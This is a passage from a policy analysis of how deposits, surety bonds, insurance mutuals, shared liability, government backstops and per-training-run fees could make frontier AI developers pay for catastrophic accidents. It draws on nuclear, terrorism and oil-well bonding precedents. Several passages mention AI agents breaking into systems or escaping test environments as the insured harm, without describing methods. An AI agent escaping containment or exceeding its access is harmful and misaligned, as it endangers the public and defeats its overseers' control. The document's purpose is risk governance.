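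Courts could also restrict forfeiture. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that makes one side give up much more than the harm it caused. A statute could authorise larger forfeitures, but a developer that lost $5 billion over a modest break-in might still argue that the forfeiture was an unconstitutionally excessive fine.

Moral hazard can affect whoever holds the deposit. An employer who could keep a worker's deposit would be tempted to accuse the worker of shirking. Similarly, a regulator that kept forfeited deposits for its own budget would gain by finding that a harm had occurred. Forfeited money should therefore go to victims or repairs, and someone other than the regulator should decide whether the developer forfeits the deposit.

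### Designing a deposit for AI

A legislature would first have to decide what triggers the deposit. A threshold of computing power, such as the 10²⁶ operations in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, is the easiest rule to apply before training begins. But two runs of the same size can carry very different risks, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. Capability is a better guide to danger, but developers would have to pay in instalments as tests revealed it, as with staged premiums. An accident between tests could then happen before the deposit was large enough to compensate victims. A licensing authority could consider computing power, test results and the developer's record, but most countries would have to create such an authority. A workable compromise would be a basic deposit set by computing power, with additions when tests found dangerous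 abilities.

Perrings's rule for setting the sum requires officials to agree on the worst believable case. He remarks that Chernobyl may not have changed the probability of a meltdown at similar plants, but it greatly changed how believable people found one. Deposits set by his rule could therefore jump after a widely reported accident and fall gradually in quiet years, even if the risk stayed the same. Officials who considered extinction believable would have no upper limit on the sum. In practice they would probably pick a sum that developers could afford and adjust it using a published scale of test results.

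Costanza and Cornwell propose a quasi-judicial panel that would settle disputes about refunds using independent scientific advice. A panel for AI deposits would need the developer's logs, as with a catastrophe bond, and should have the option of taking only part of the deposit, as in their scheme. If OpenAI had posted $5 billion and stood to lose all of it for any break-in, it would have had a very strong reason to hide what its agents did to Hugging Face. Developers would have a reason to report break-ins if the panel charged them for the actual damage and added a large penalty for concealment.

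The hardest choice is when to release the deposit. A mining company can show an inspector a restored hillside, but a developer can show only that a training run ended without an escape. It can't prove that nobody has copied the model's weights, which a thief could use years later. If developers had to prove that no harm would ever follow, they would never get their money back. A fixed release date solves that problem, but the deposit would no longer be there to compensate people harmed after that date.

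Long release periods are expensive. If a developer trained one frontier model a year and had to leave $5 billion on deposit for ten years after each, it would eventually have $50 billion locked up, at a cost of $4 billion a year. If the regulator returned a tenth of each deposit every year, the total would level off at $27.5 billion and the cost at $2.2 billion a year. Gradual release also makes sense if defenders learn to cope with older models, although a thief might retrain an old model to make it more dangerous. A regulator could return the part that covers training accidents soon after the run and keep a smaller part for theft and misuse. For models with published weights, it could hold the smaller part for five years, the period of liability in the Future of Life Institute's bill. One permanent deposit for each developer would be simpler and cheaper than one for each model, but the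 developer would have to refill it after a forfeiture.

### Surety bonds

A surety bond gives the regulator a guarantee without locking up the developer's cash. A surety company, usually an insurer, promises to pay up to a fixed sum if the developer doesn't, and then tries to recover the money from the developer. American building contractors have had to provide such guarantees for federal projects since 1935. Costanza and Cornwell put the usual fee at 1% to 5% of the bond. If the developer paid this fee every year, a $5 billion bond would cost it $50 million to $250 million a year, compared with $400 million for locking up its own money.

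Because the developer must repay the surety, it keeps most of its incentive to take care. But the surety loses money only if the developer cannot repay, so its fee depends mainly on the developer's finances. In the heavy-tail example with a = 1, the yearly chance of a loss above the developer's $50 billion in assets is 1 in 5,000. The surety's expected loss on a $5 billion bond would then be about $1 million a year, and it could offer a discount of only about $500,000 for halving the risk of an accident. A start-up with few assets would pay a fee that depended much more on its safety. Kuwana (2010) modelled firms' limited wealth more precisely and found that surety bonds can control environmental risk better than liability insurance.

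Probably no one would guarantee such sums. Five developers with bonds of $5 billion each would need $25 billion in guarantees, and Trout expects the insurance industry to cover one developer for no more than about $500 million. A surety can also demand collateral, which would require the developer to lock up money after all.

Regulators may also have to sue to collect on a bond. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates oil and gas, won judgments for the full amount of two well-plugging bonds, but an appeals court reversed them and ordered that the commission get nothing from the surety, according to the opinion published by Leagle. With cash in escrow, the money would at least be set aside before any dispute began.

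*Rethinking the Function of Financial Assurance for End-of-Life Obligations* (Mackie and Besco, 2020) lists other forms of financial assurance that regulators accept, including bank guarantees, parent-company guarantees, and self-bonds. With a self-bond, the company shows that it can pay but sets no money aside. A self-bond from a frontier developer would do nothing to solve the judgment-proof problem, because the same accident could wipe out the assets behind the promise.

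### What happened when Texas required bonds

When an oil company goes bankrupt without plugging its wells, the wells can leak into groundwater and the state has to pay to plug them. Texas extended its bond requirement to all operators from March 2002. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the change to study how firms behave when bankruptcy protects them less. Each operator had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, in a month the state had assigned, so Boomhower could compare firms that had bonds with otherwise similar firms that did not yet have them.

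Many small firms left the industry. The table gives the estimated share of firms that left each year, with years running from March to February.

| | 2001 | 2002, when the rule took effect | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |
| All firms | 9.2% | 14.9% | 5.5% |

Boomhower estimates that the number of abandoned wells per lease among departing firms fell by 65%. Violations of water protection rules fell by about 25%, and blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69%. The estimated fall in blowouts is 51% when compared with Louisiana, which did not change its rules. Both violations and blowouts are measured from June 2001, when the law passed, so firms may have begun to adjust before they had to post anything.

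Drillers could post cash, a letter of credit or a surety bond. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that companies selling the bonds set prices according to each driller's finances and safety record. The small firms with the worst records left, and output at the smaller firms that remained fell by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records, and some of the rest may have cost society more than it was worth.

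The Texas results are good evidence that a bond can remove firms that profit from being unable to pay, but they may not apply to frontier developers. Large Texas drillers hardly changed their behaviour. According to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, an operator with up to ten wells had to post a $25,000 bond. This was very large for the smallest fifth of firms, which had revenues of less than $27,000 a year. By comparison, a $5 billion deposit would be a tenth of the example developer's assets. Plugging a well is also a predictable job with a known price, unlike preventing an accident that has never happened. The fall in blowouts is closer to what an AI deposit would need to achieve, but part of it probably came from dangerous operators leaving the industry, and frontier AI has few small operators to remove.

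Coal mining offers similar support. After decades of abandoned mines, a 1977 federal law strengthened the bonds that guarantee the restoration of mined land. Resources' *Show Me the Money* credits those bonds with much of the improvement that followed. Boyd reviewed American rules more broadly and found that financial assurance significantly improves deterrence and the recovery of cleanup costs, though the rules need improvement.

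### When the bond is too small

A company with little else to lose will abandon a site whenever cleaning it up costs more than the bond. Costanza and Cornwell report that some regulators set mining bonds so low that companies saved money by defaulting. Oil regulators have also set bonds too low. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that bonds fell short of the average cost of plugging abandoned wells in 11 of the 13 American states it examined. In *Fueling Failure*, the campaign group Public Citizen examined the largest oil and gas bankruptcies of 2018 to 2020. The companies had $281 million in bonds but estimated their environmental liabilities at $1.6 billion, and by another estimate the cleanup could cost $10.3 billion.

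The Railroad Commission of Texas says operators responsibly plug about 86% of wells. The state pays to plug many of the rest, and its average cost per well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. A $25,000 bond for ten wells would have covered plugging one in 2016 and less than half of one in 2026. McFarland notes that Texas had last revised its bond amounts in 1991. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026) reports that officials knew of at least 15,913 abandoned wells on federal and tribal land by the end of 2021.

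A deposit amount written into an AI law could become outdated much faster than one for plugging wells. The cost of plugging a Texas well slightly more than doubled in ten years, and AI capabilities change much faster than that. Legislators would do better to specify how and how often a regulator should recalculate the deposit than to fix an amount. They should also expect developers to lobby against every increase.

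## Who pays above the limit of private cover

Insurers might sell a frontier developer $500 million of cover, and the first catastrophe bonds might add a few hundred million more. Almost all of the loss from a $100 billion accident would exceed that cover and fall on the developer, its rivals, insurers acting under a legal duty, the state, or the victims. Anyone who agrees beforehand to pay part of that loss can charge the developer for the promise. Governments that have made such promises for nuclear accidents and terrorism have usually charged too little, or nothing, for the largest losses.

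### Mutuals and compulsory pools

Trout wants frontier developers to form a mutual, an insurance company that its customers own. Each member would pay premiums according to its risk and the amount of training it did. In Trout's version no single member would control the board, so the mutual could make demands that a captive, an insurer owned by the company it covers, never would.

Suppose five developers each paid in $4 billion. The mutual could then pay for a $20 billion accident, about as much as Trout thinks private insurers could ever cover for one company. If each member could have earned 8 percentage points more by keeping the money in its own business, this would cost it $320 million a year. Members could pay in less and promise the rest, but an AI disaster might ruin their share prices just when the mutual asked for the money. The largest developers could pay for a $20 billion accident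 themselves, so the mutual would mainly protect smaller members. The larger benefit is that someone with money at stake would inspect every member.

As owners, members would lose money when another member has an accident, so they would want the others to be careful, but as customers they would also want low premiums and few demands. They would agree more easily on rules that restrain one careless member than on rules that cost all of them a lot.

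American nuclear utilities have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, whose members must also join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute inspects plants and spreads good practice. Trout describes a case in which a utility ignored the institute's warnings, so the institute took its warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold. Trout gives insurers much of the credit, though federal regulation and better equipment must have contributed too.

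Utilities seldom compete for the same customers, so a plant in Georgia loses nothing by helping one in Illinois. AI developers compete fiercely, and a full account of how an agent escaped might show rivals what an unreleased model can do and how the developer trained it. Victims' lawyers could also use the account in court. The mutual's own engineers could read the logs in confidence and tell the other members only about the flaw and its repair. That would work if members trusted the engineers, but the engineers might later take jobs with a rival.

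Antitrust law is a further worry, because companies that meet to discuss safety could also agree to limit output or raise prices. Trout points out that the McCarran-Ferguson Act shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law. The shield does not cover boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a developer. This protects newcomers but may make it hard to expel a reckless member. The act protects only the business of insurance, so an agreement among members to delay their training runs might fall outside it.

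If developers did not form a mutual, a legislature could force insurers to provide cover through a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share one kind of risk. If every American property and casualty insurer contributed 1% of its capital, the pool could pay about $10 billion. It would also keep the full benefit of its inspections and research, because it would be the only seller.

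Trout expects a compulsory pool to bring higher premiums and more hostile relations than a mutual, and thinks the threat of a pool could make developers form a mutual themselves. A state would also have to regulate the pool's prices, because reluctant insurers could otherwise set a premium so high that nobody could afford to train a model. If the state kept the premium too low, the insurers' other customers would probably pay for part of the risk.

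### Making developers pay for their rivals

The law could also make developers liable for one another's accidents. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a developer causes a catastrophe it cannot pay for, the other frontier developers should pay the rest. He takes the idea from the American state funds that use money from surviving insurers to pay an insolvent insurer's customers.

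Each developer's share would depend on its riskiness. Friedman suggests a formula based on a developer's computing power, the number of parameters in its models and its revenue from AI. The agency that insures American bank deposits uses a similar kind of formula to calculate what each bank owes. Suppose the formula used only computing power and revenue, weighted equally. A developer with 40% of the surviving companies' computing power and 20% of their revenue would pay 30% of the excess. If the accident cost $100 billion and the developer responsible could pay only $50 billion, the surviving developer would owe 30% of the remaining $50 billion, or $15 billion.

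These measures are easy to check, but they mostly reflect size. A developer that built much better barriers around its test computers would owe as much as before. Friedman argues that safer companies would owe less, but that would require the formula to include test results or inspections, which would be as hard to price as they are for insurers.

The heavy-tail example shows how much risk the scheme would move. With a = 1, a developer causes an average of about $79 million in harm a year, counting losses up to $1 trillion. Suppose five developers each have $50 billion in assets.

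| Part of the loss | Who pays | Average yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| First $50 billion | The responsible developer | $49 million |
| $50 billion to $250 billion | The other four developers | $16 million |
| $250 billion to $1 trillion | Victims or the state | $14 million |

The developers together would bear 82% of the average harm instead of 62%, which is a substantial gain for victims. But each of the other four would have only about $4 million a year at stake in this developer's conduct. Halving its chance of an accident would save the four a total of $8 million a year, which would pay for some inspectors but probably not for a dispute with a powerful competitor.

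The responsible developer's own incentive stays the same, because its rivals pay only after it has lost everything. Friedman thinks this is the simplest way to limit moral hazard, but he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough or leave its staff and technology to less scrupulous owners. He would therefore consider making rivals pay sooner. If they started paying at $20 billion, the developer's expected cost would fall from $49 million to $40 million, which would weaken its incentive to take care. Treating the rivals' payments as loans to the developer would restore some of that incentive.

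In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman expects the shared risk to make companies watch one another, exchange safety tools and agree on outside audits. His model is the mutuals that many large American law firms have formed with their competitors. He thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive an antitrust challenge but suggests an explicit exemption to remove doubt.

The same incentive could encourage concealment. A developer would pay for a rival's accident only if a court held the rival liable, so every developer would gain if the victims lost their case. Companies that knew of a rival's carelessness might keep quiet after an accident, or help pay for its lawyers. To prevent this, the law could reduce the share of the bill owed by any company that had reported the danger to a regulator beforehand. An antitrust exemption would also have to cover safety agreements without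 protecting agreements on prices.

The nuclear industry's experience only modestly supports the idea that shared liability leads to monitoring. Since 1975, American law has made reactor operators share the cost of one another's large accidents, but according to Trout, they formed no mutual or effective self-regulatory body until after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This was a weak test because the early charge was only $5 million per reactor, but it suggests that companies may give little thought beforehand to a bill they would owe only after a disaster.

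### How the nuclear scheme works

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers would not cover nuclear accidents alone. The present scheme for large commercial reactors has these steps:

1. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of private insurers, and pays the premium every year.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator pays an equal share of the excess for each of its reactors, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge of up to 5% can raise this to about $166 million.
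3. No operator has to pay more than about $25 million per reactor in one year, so collecting the full charge would take more than six years.
4. The law caps total liability at the sum of the two layers. With about 95 reactors, that is roughly $16 billion.
5. If the damage exceeds the cap, Congress has promised to review the accident and take whatever action it considers necessary to compensate the public.

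Trout and colleagues put the second layer at about $13 billion, which matches the charge before the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raised it for inflation in 2023. They describe the government as paying for a third layer, but the law sets aside no money for it. A future Congress would have to decide how much to pay and who should provide it. Congress extended the act in 2024 until the end of 2065.

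Economists disagree about how much the cap subsidizes nuclear power. In 1990 Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated the subsidy at about $22 million a year for each reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the method in 1998 and arrived at about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 in 2008. They all had to estimate how often accidents would exceed the cap, using data from almost no accidents.

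Defenders of the act can point out that, in return, operators must carry insurance and pay for accidents at plants they do not own, which few other industries do. Trout and colleagues add that the system has made a modest profit for the government. But profits in years without a disaster are weak evidence of the value of a promise to pay for one. Japan's government puts the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at well over $100 billion, many times the American cap, although part of that is for dismantling the plant.

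The government used to charge reactor operators for indemnity up to a fixed limit, but the fee depended only on a reactor's power, so running it more carefully did not lower the fee. At the original rate of $30 a year per megawatt of heat, the operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year for up to $500 million of indemnity. That would cover the expected payout only if the full amount came due less often than once every 5,500 years. Congress later phased out this indemnity for large reactors as the operators' shared layer of cover grew.

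### How the terrorism scheme works

After the attacks of September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover that many bank loans required. The withdrawal stopped major construction projects and grounded aircraft. Trout and colleagues estimate the total economic cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in today's money, including $56 billion for lost lives and property. They attribute most of the rest to changes in consumer behaviour, and think the loss of insurance made the damage worse.

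The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 brought insurers back by committing the government to share very large losses. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. The Treasury pays only after it has certified an act of terrorism and the year's insured losses have passed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance the act covers. Above the deductible, the insurer pays 20% of its losses and the Treasury pays 80%. Once total losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither has to pay any more.

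The Treasury must then recover some of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies across the country. This recoupment equals 140% of the Treasury's payments up to the point where insurers and policyholders have borne a set total for the industry. Beyond that point, the Treasury may recover more. The table assumes deductibles of $10 billion and an industry total of $50 billion.

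| | $40 billion attack | $100 billion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers pay | $16 billion | $28 billion |
| Treasury pays | $24 billion | $72 billion |
| Treasury must recover | $33.6 billion | $30.8 billion |
| Net cost to taxpayers | −$9.6 billion | $41.2 billion |

Taxpayers make a net gain after the smaller attack and subsidise the losses from the larger one. The scheme does not reward care in either case, because the government charges nothing before an attack and afterwards applies the same percentage surcharge to all policyholders, however careful they were. Trout cites a comparison with other countries' programmes that found evidence of moral hazard among American insurers. A government can charge for a backstop, as Britain does. Its terrorism pool, Pool Re, collects premiums from insurers in advance and pays the British Treasury for the Treasury's guarantee.

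The 2019 renewal keeps the American programme running until 31 December 2027. Most commercial policies last a year, so those that begin during 2027 will run past that date, and insurers may exclude terrorism for the months after it unless Congress extends the programme first. CSIS notes that the act covers cyberattacks that the Treasury certifies as terrorism. It would not cover an AI agent that escaped by accident, because no terrorist would have been involved.

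### What a free top layer leaves out of the price

Suppose a government gave AI developers a backstop on the same scale as the nuclear one, with $500 million of private insurance, an industry layer up to $16 billion, and a free public guarantee above that. The table applies this backstop to the developer in the heavy-tail example, which has a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss above $1 billion, and again counts losses up to $1 trillion.

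| Average yearly loss | a = 1.5 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance, first $500 million | $5 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Industry layer, up to $16 billion | $20 million | $33 million | $48 million |
| Public guarantee, up to $1 trillion | $4 million | $41 million | $188 million |
| Share covered by the public guarantee | 15% | 52% | 78% |

The private insurer's expected loss is $5 million in every column, but the free guarantee would be worth $4 million a year to the least dangerous developer and $188 million to the most dangerous. It would therefore give the largest subsidy to the developer whose accidents could do the most damage.

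A free public guarantee makes a developer less careful only when it pays for losses that the developer would otherwise have borne. A developer that would go bankrupt in a $100 billion accident already ignores most of that loss, and compensating the victims does not change its position. But a developer with $50 billion in assets could pay for the whole industry layer and another $34 billion, so a guarantee that began at $16 billion would relieve it of a large part of its liability. The government could avoid this by paying victims at once and then recovering the money from the developer until its assets ran out.

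### When developers expect a rescue

Governments may provide a free backstop even if they never promise one. Trout argues that no government can credibly refuse to help the victims of a major disaster or to rescue an industry that the economy depends on. Expecting help from the state can make people careless, a form of moral hazard that economists call charity hazard. Banks that expected a rescue before the 2008 financial crisis are the usual example.

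In the first example, a developer with $50 billion in assets and a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss had an expected cost of $50 million a year. If its owners believe there is a 40% chance that the government would save the company and their investment, their expected cost falls to $30 million a year, and halving the risk is worth $15 million a year to them instead of $25 million.

Developers have some reason to expect government help. American administrations of both parties have treated AI as important to the economy and national security. Trout and colleagues cite estimates that AI investment added more than one percentage point to American growth in 2025, and that the leading AI companies account for about three-quarters of the rise in the share prices of large American companies since ChatGPT's launch. Letting a large developer fail after an accident could therefore hurt many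 people who had nothing to do with the accident.

Trout notes that a government facing public anger might also restrict the industry instead of rescuing it, as happened to nuclear power after Three Mile Island. He briefly examined the 2010 *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill and found little sign of charity to the companies responsible, though they relied on the government's emergency services. The more likely developers think punishment is, the less the prospect of a rescue will reduce the care they take.

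A formal backstop lets the government demand something in return for help it would probably give anyway. Trout and colleagues mention premiums, security requirements and disclosure rules. The government also runs classified tests of whether models help people build weapons or attack computer networks. No private insurer could run these tests, but the government could give insurers summary scores. A badly written guarantee could, however, make developers more confident that they would be rescued, so the law should make clear that the money is for victims and that shareholders can still lose everything.

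### Trout's fee for each training run

A state that will pay for the largest losses could charge developers for them in advance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes a compulsory programme in which developers pay the government a fee for every training run above a certain size. In return, the government would indemnify them for disasters that private insurers cannot cover. He writes that the fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. For the risk of extinction, it could only be a tax, because no government would be left to pay claims.

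The fee would depend on effective compute, which is the number of operations in the run multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms. A run of 10²⁶ operations with algorithms twice as efficient as the standard would count as 2 × 10²⁶. A government agency would estimate the damage from each kind of disaster, and experts would estimate the probabilities. Trout gives no formula, but the simplest one for a run of size C would be

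fee = p₁(C) × L₁ + p₂(C) × L₂ + …,

where each p is the probability of one kind of disaster and each L is its cost. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion cyberattack would add $100 million to the fee. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion pandemic would add $1 billion.

Developers know a lot about these probabilities but would want to understate them. Trout would therefore survey developers and independent experts together every year, using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer, and the method rewards answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents say the risk is above 1 in 1,000, but the group predicted on average that only 20% would. Each of them scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. The other 70% each score ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, because the group expected 80% to give their answer.

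The method encourages honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Someone who thinks the risk is high expects high answers to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, and so expects to earn most by giving one. This works only if most respondents are honest and do not coordinate. Trout would ensure that most of them had no stake in the fee, impose heavy fines for collusion, and reward whistleblowers.

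Honest experts can still disagree widely. Suppose five of them put the chance of the $10 trillion pandemic at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million. The median is 1 in 10,000, which gives a fee of $1 billion. The average is about 1 in 450, which gives a fee of $22 billion, and $20 billion of that comes from the most worried expert. Trout's paper does not specify whether the government should use the median or the average. The average is the natural choice for calculating an expected loss if each expert is equally likely to be right, but it gives one extreme answer great influence. The Bayesian Truth Serum cannot settle this choice because it compares the experts' answers with one another, not with actual disasters.

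The choice between a mean and a median also affects how easily a developer could manipulate the fee. To stop developers from lowering their own fees, Trout suggests leaving out each developer's answers when calculating what it owes. A developer could still raise its rivals' fees by exaggerating the danger. If the government averaged 100 answers, a single answer of 10% would add 0.1 percentage points to the probability and $10 billion to each rival's fee for the pandemic risk. A median would be much harder to manipulate but would give little weight to a well-informed minority that expected disaster.

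Extinction makes the calculation even less stable. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. Multiplying that by eight billion people gives about $100 quadrillion, without counting future generations. A 1 in a million chance of extinction would then add $100 billion to the fee for a training run, while a 1 in a billion chance would add $100 million. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median respondent put the chance of an extinction-level event from AI at 5%, and a tenth put it at 25% or more. Those estimates cover AI as a whole rather than single training runs, but even a tiny part of a 5% risk would produce a fee that no developer could pay. The government would have to cap the fee or, if it believed the estimates, forbid the run.

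The fee would mainly affect the amount of training that developers did. Trout criticises the old nuclear fee for depending only on a reactor's power, yet his own fee would depend mainly on the size of the training run. A developer with excellent containment would pay the same as a careless one for the same size of run, unless the survey asked about particular safeguards and an inspector confirmed that the developer used them. Still, a $1 billion fee would influence decisions about training far more than a $30 million insurance premium.

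Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, because safer training could lower every developer's future fees. The government would add to the developers' contributions using a formula called quadratic financing, which sets a project's total funding at the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gave $4 million, the project would get $4 million. If four gave $1 million each, it would get $16 million, including $12 million from the government. The formula favours research that many developers find useful, but it also rewards developers who secretly agree to support one another's projects.

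MATS's *Cristian Trout*, a description of research projects he supervises, calls predicting losses better the critical challenge for a good backstop. It also mentions an alternative in which the government requires security measures instead of trying to price the risk.

### Combining the layers

Several proposals would divide losses among insurers, developers and the state, much as the nuclear scheme does. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* would adapt that scheme to AI in areas such as health care and self-driving vehicles. For frontier models, Stetler (2025) recommends three tiers of cover in *Reinsuring AI*, and the 2026 report by Trout and colleagues outlines layers of cover for catastrophes.

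| | Trout's fee | Stetler's three tiers | Trout and colleagues' tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurers | Not involved in this programme | Compulsory liability insurance | Early layers, with some risk passed to bond investors |
| Developers as a group | Pay fees and help fund research | A pool for recurring, non-catastrophic losses | A mutual, and possibly liability for one another's unpaid losses |
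| The state | Indemnifies developers directly | Reinsures the largest losses | Pays for losses above the private layers |
| How the state could encourage care | A fee based on estimated risk | Safety standards for eligibility | Premiums, security requirements and disclosure |

Stetler's pool would cover recurring losses, unlike the nuclear industry's shared layer, which pays only for rare, very large accidents. Insurers can price recurring losses best, because these produce claims data. If developers shared them, each would pay for only part of its own frequent accidents and might do less to prevent them, unless its contributions depended on its accident record. The pool could still be useful early on if insurers refused to cover even ordinary AI losses. Stetler also argues that public reinsurance would help the government detect new dangers sooner, which is plausible if insurers and developers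 had to report their losses to qualify for it.

Trout and colleagues would have a mutual cover losses that ordinary insurers cannot afford, which suits the shortage of insurance better. They treat their four sources of protection as possible parts of a solution and leave a full design to later work. CSIS attributes to them an AI scheme with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. However, the figures in their discussion describe nuclear power, and their diagram for AI shows only illustrative proportions. Copying the nuclear figures would make little sense, because five developers could match what 95 reactors provide together by promising about $3 billion each, and the example developer could pay the full $16 billion alone. An industry layer for the largest developers would need a far higher limit to give victims much extra money.

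CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered backstop but wait for loss data before fixing its size. It also wants the law to specify in advance what kind of model failure and how large a loss would trigger the backstop, and which official would certify the event. A vague trigger could leave victims waiting years for payment. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years arguing over whether a vaguely worded war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses from the NotPetya cyberattack. They settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

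A free government backstop would be a subsidy to developers from the day the law took effect, because nobody can know beforehand that the government will never have to pay. In the heavy-tail example, a free guarantee above $16 billion has an expected cost to the government of $4 million to $188 million a year for each developer. CSIS adds that a backstop would cost nothing if AI catastrophes never happened, but that is true only of the payments the government would actually make.

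## How insurers and regulators could divide the work

Insurers, bond investors and governments can share the cost of an AI accident only if someone first decides how much cover a developer must hold, who tests the model and what counts as an accident. Regulators already have some of the powers needed. In the United States, state insurance departments supervise insurers, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, tests models. None of them can currently stop a dangerous training run or make a developer buy insurance.

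### One training run from plan to claim

A legislature has to decide before a training run begins whether to make insurance compulsory, because a developer without enough assets to pay a large court judgment has little reason to buy it voluntarily. The required amount should depend on how much damage the model could do and how much cover insurers can supply. An AI regulator acting alone might demand $20 billion of cover that nobody sells, which would unintentionally ban the run, while an insurance supervisor might require only $500 million because that is what insurers offer. The legislature could require the two agencies to recalculate the amount together every year.

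An insurer wants tests that predict the claims it would have to pay, so it has little reason to test for a disaster with losses far above its coverage limit. The AI regulator should therefore set a minimum list of tests that includes the worst cases, and insurers could add their own.

Confidential results are harder to handle, because a report on how an agent got out of its test environment could help an attacker or a rival. The regulator, the auditor and the insurer need the whole report, but dozens of funds might buy a catastrophe bond, and the auditor could give them scores instead. But a company that hides an important fact from investors when it sells a bond may be committing fraud under American securities law. A developer with an alarming result that it can't safely disclose might therefore have to postpone the sale.

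Insurers should set the premium and investors the bond's coupon, since they will bear the loss. If a regulator set these prices, they would no longer reflect what insurers and investors thought of the risk. The exception is a compulsory pool, where a regulator could set the price because the pool has no competitors.

Halfway through a training run, new tests might show that the model has become much better at hacking. The insurer could raise the premium or require stronger safeguards. If it withdrew cover, the developer might find a less strict insurer, so the law should require the first insurer to tell the AI regulator why it withdrew. An order to stop training should come from a public authority, because the order protects people who have no contract with the insurer. The developer should be able to challenge the order in court.

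If an agent escapes anyway, an independent panel with access to the logs should decide whether the accident met a bond's trigger, and a court should decide whether the developer is liable. An incident report to the regulator should not release the money by itself, because the developer would then have a financial reason to distort its reports.

| Decision | Who should make it | American law in late 2026 |
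|---|---|---|
| Whether cover is compulsory, and how much | The legislature, with yearly updates by regulators | No frontier AI law requires cover |
| Which tests to run | The AI regulator sets a minimum and insurers add to it | Developers mostly choose |
| Who sees the full results | The AI regulator, the auditor and the insurer | Illinois gives auditors access from 2028, and others need the developer's consent |
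| The premium or coupon | Insurers and investors | The same |
| Whether an accident meets a trigger | An independent panel | Whoever the contract names |
| Whether training must stop | The AI regulator, subject to a court | No AI regulator has this power, though victims can ask a court for an order |

### Insurance and securities regulators

American states supervise insurers separately and coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which writes model rules but can't enforce them. State regulators check that an insurer can pay its claims. New York generally forbids an insurer from risking more than 10% of its surplus capital on one customer's loss, so an insurer would need $5 billion of surplus to keep a $500 million policy without reinsurance. State regulators also review the wording of many policies, but they have much less control over the wording used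 by insurers outside their filing systems.

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises insurers' solvency, and Lloyd's sets further rules for its own market. In the European Union, national authorities supervise insurers, and the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) issues guidance and runs stress tests across the bloc.

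British and EU rules generally require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. This standard can miss rare AI losses. Suppose an insurer's policy for a frontier developer has a 0.1% yearly chance of costing it $300 million. On its own, the policy would need no capital, because a loss is expected only once in 1,000 years. A stress test avoids this problem because the insurer must assume that the accident has happened.

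Supervisors can also act on silent cover. In 2019 Lloyd's told its insurers to make clear whether each policy covered cyber losses, starting with property policies in 2020. Trout and colleagues want the PRA or Lloyd's to set a similar deadline for AI. They also recommend that the NAIC and Lloyd's collect figures on AI policies, premiums and losses, and that the PRA, Lloyd's and the US Treasury's Federal Insurance Office commission AI disaster scenarios. Supervisors already do similar work, so most of these measures probably need no new legislation. The measures would also correct some complacency. In surveys that Trout and colleagues cite, nearly half of Lloyd's underwriters thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses claimed to have mature controls on autonomous agents.

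So far, insurance regulators have paid more attention to insurers' own use of AI than to the AI losses insurers might have to pay. Mondaq reports that about half the states have adopted an NAIC bulletin on how insurers should govern their AI systems. Twelve states began testing a set of questions for examiners in March 2026, and the NAIC planned to adopt a final version in November. The questions include which high-risk models an insurer uses, what data it feeds them and how it oversees outside suppliers. EIOPA issued an opinion on similar matters in August 2025. These efforts protect policyholders from biased or unexplained decisions, but they don't ensure that an insurer could pay what it owed after an accident at a developer it covered.

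The two problems overlap when an insurer relies on the same model as its customers, because one failure could produce thousands of claims and disable the claims department on the same day. The NAIC is also preparing rules for companies that supply models to insurers, including AI platforms. Those rules might give regulators documents from a frontier developer, but the documents would mainly cover its service to insurers and include little about the risks of its training.

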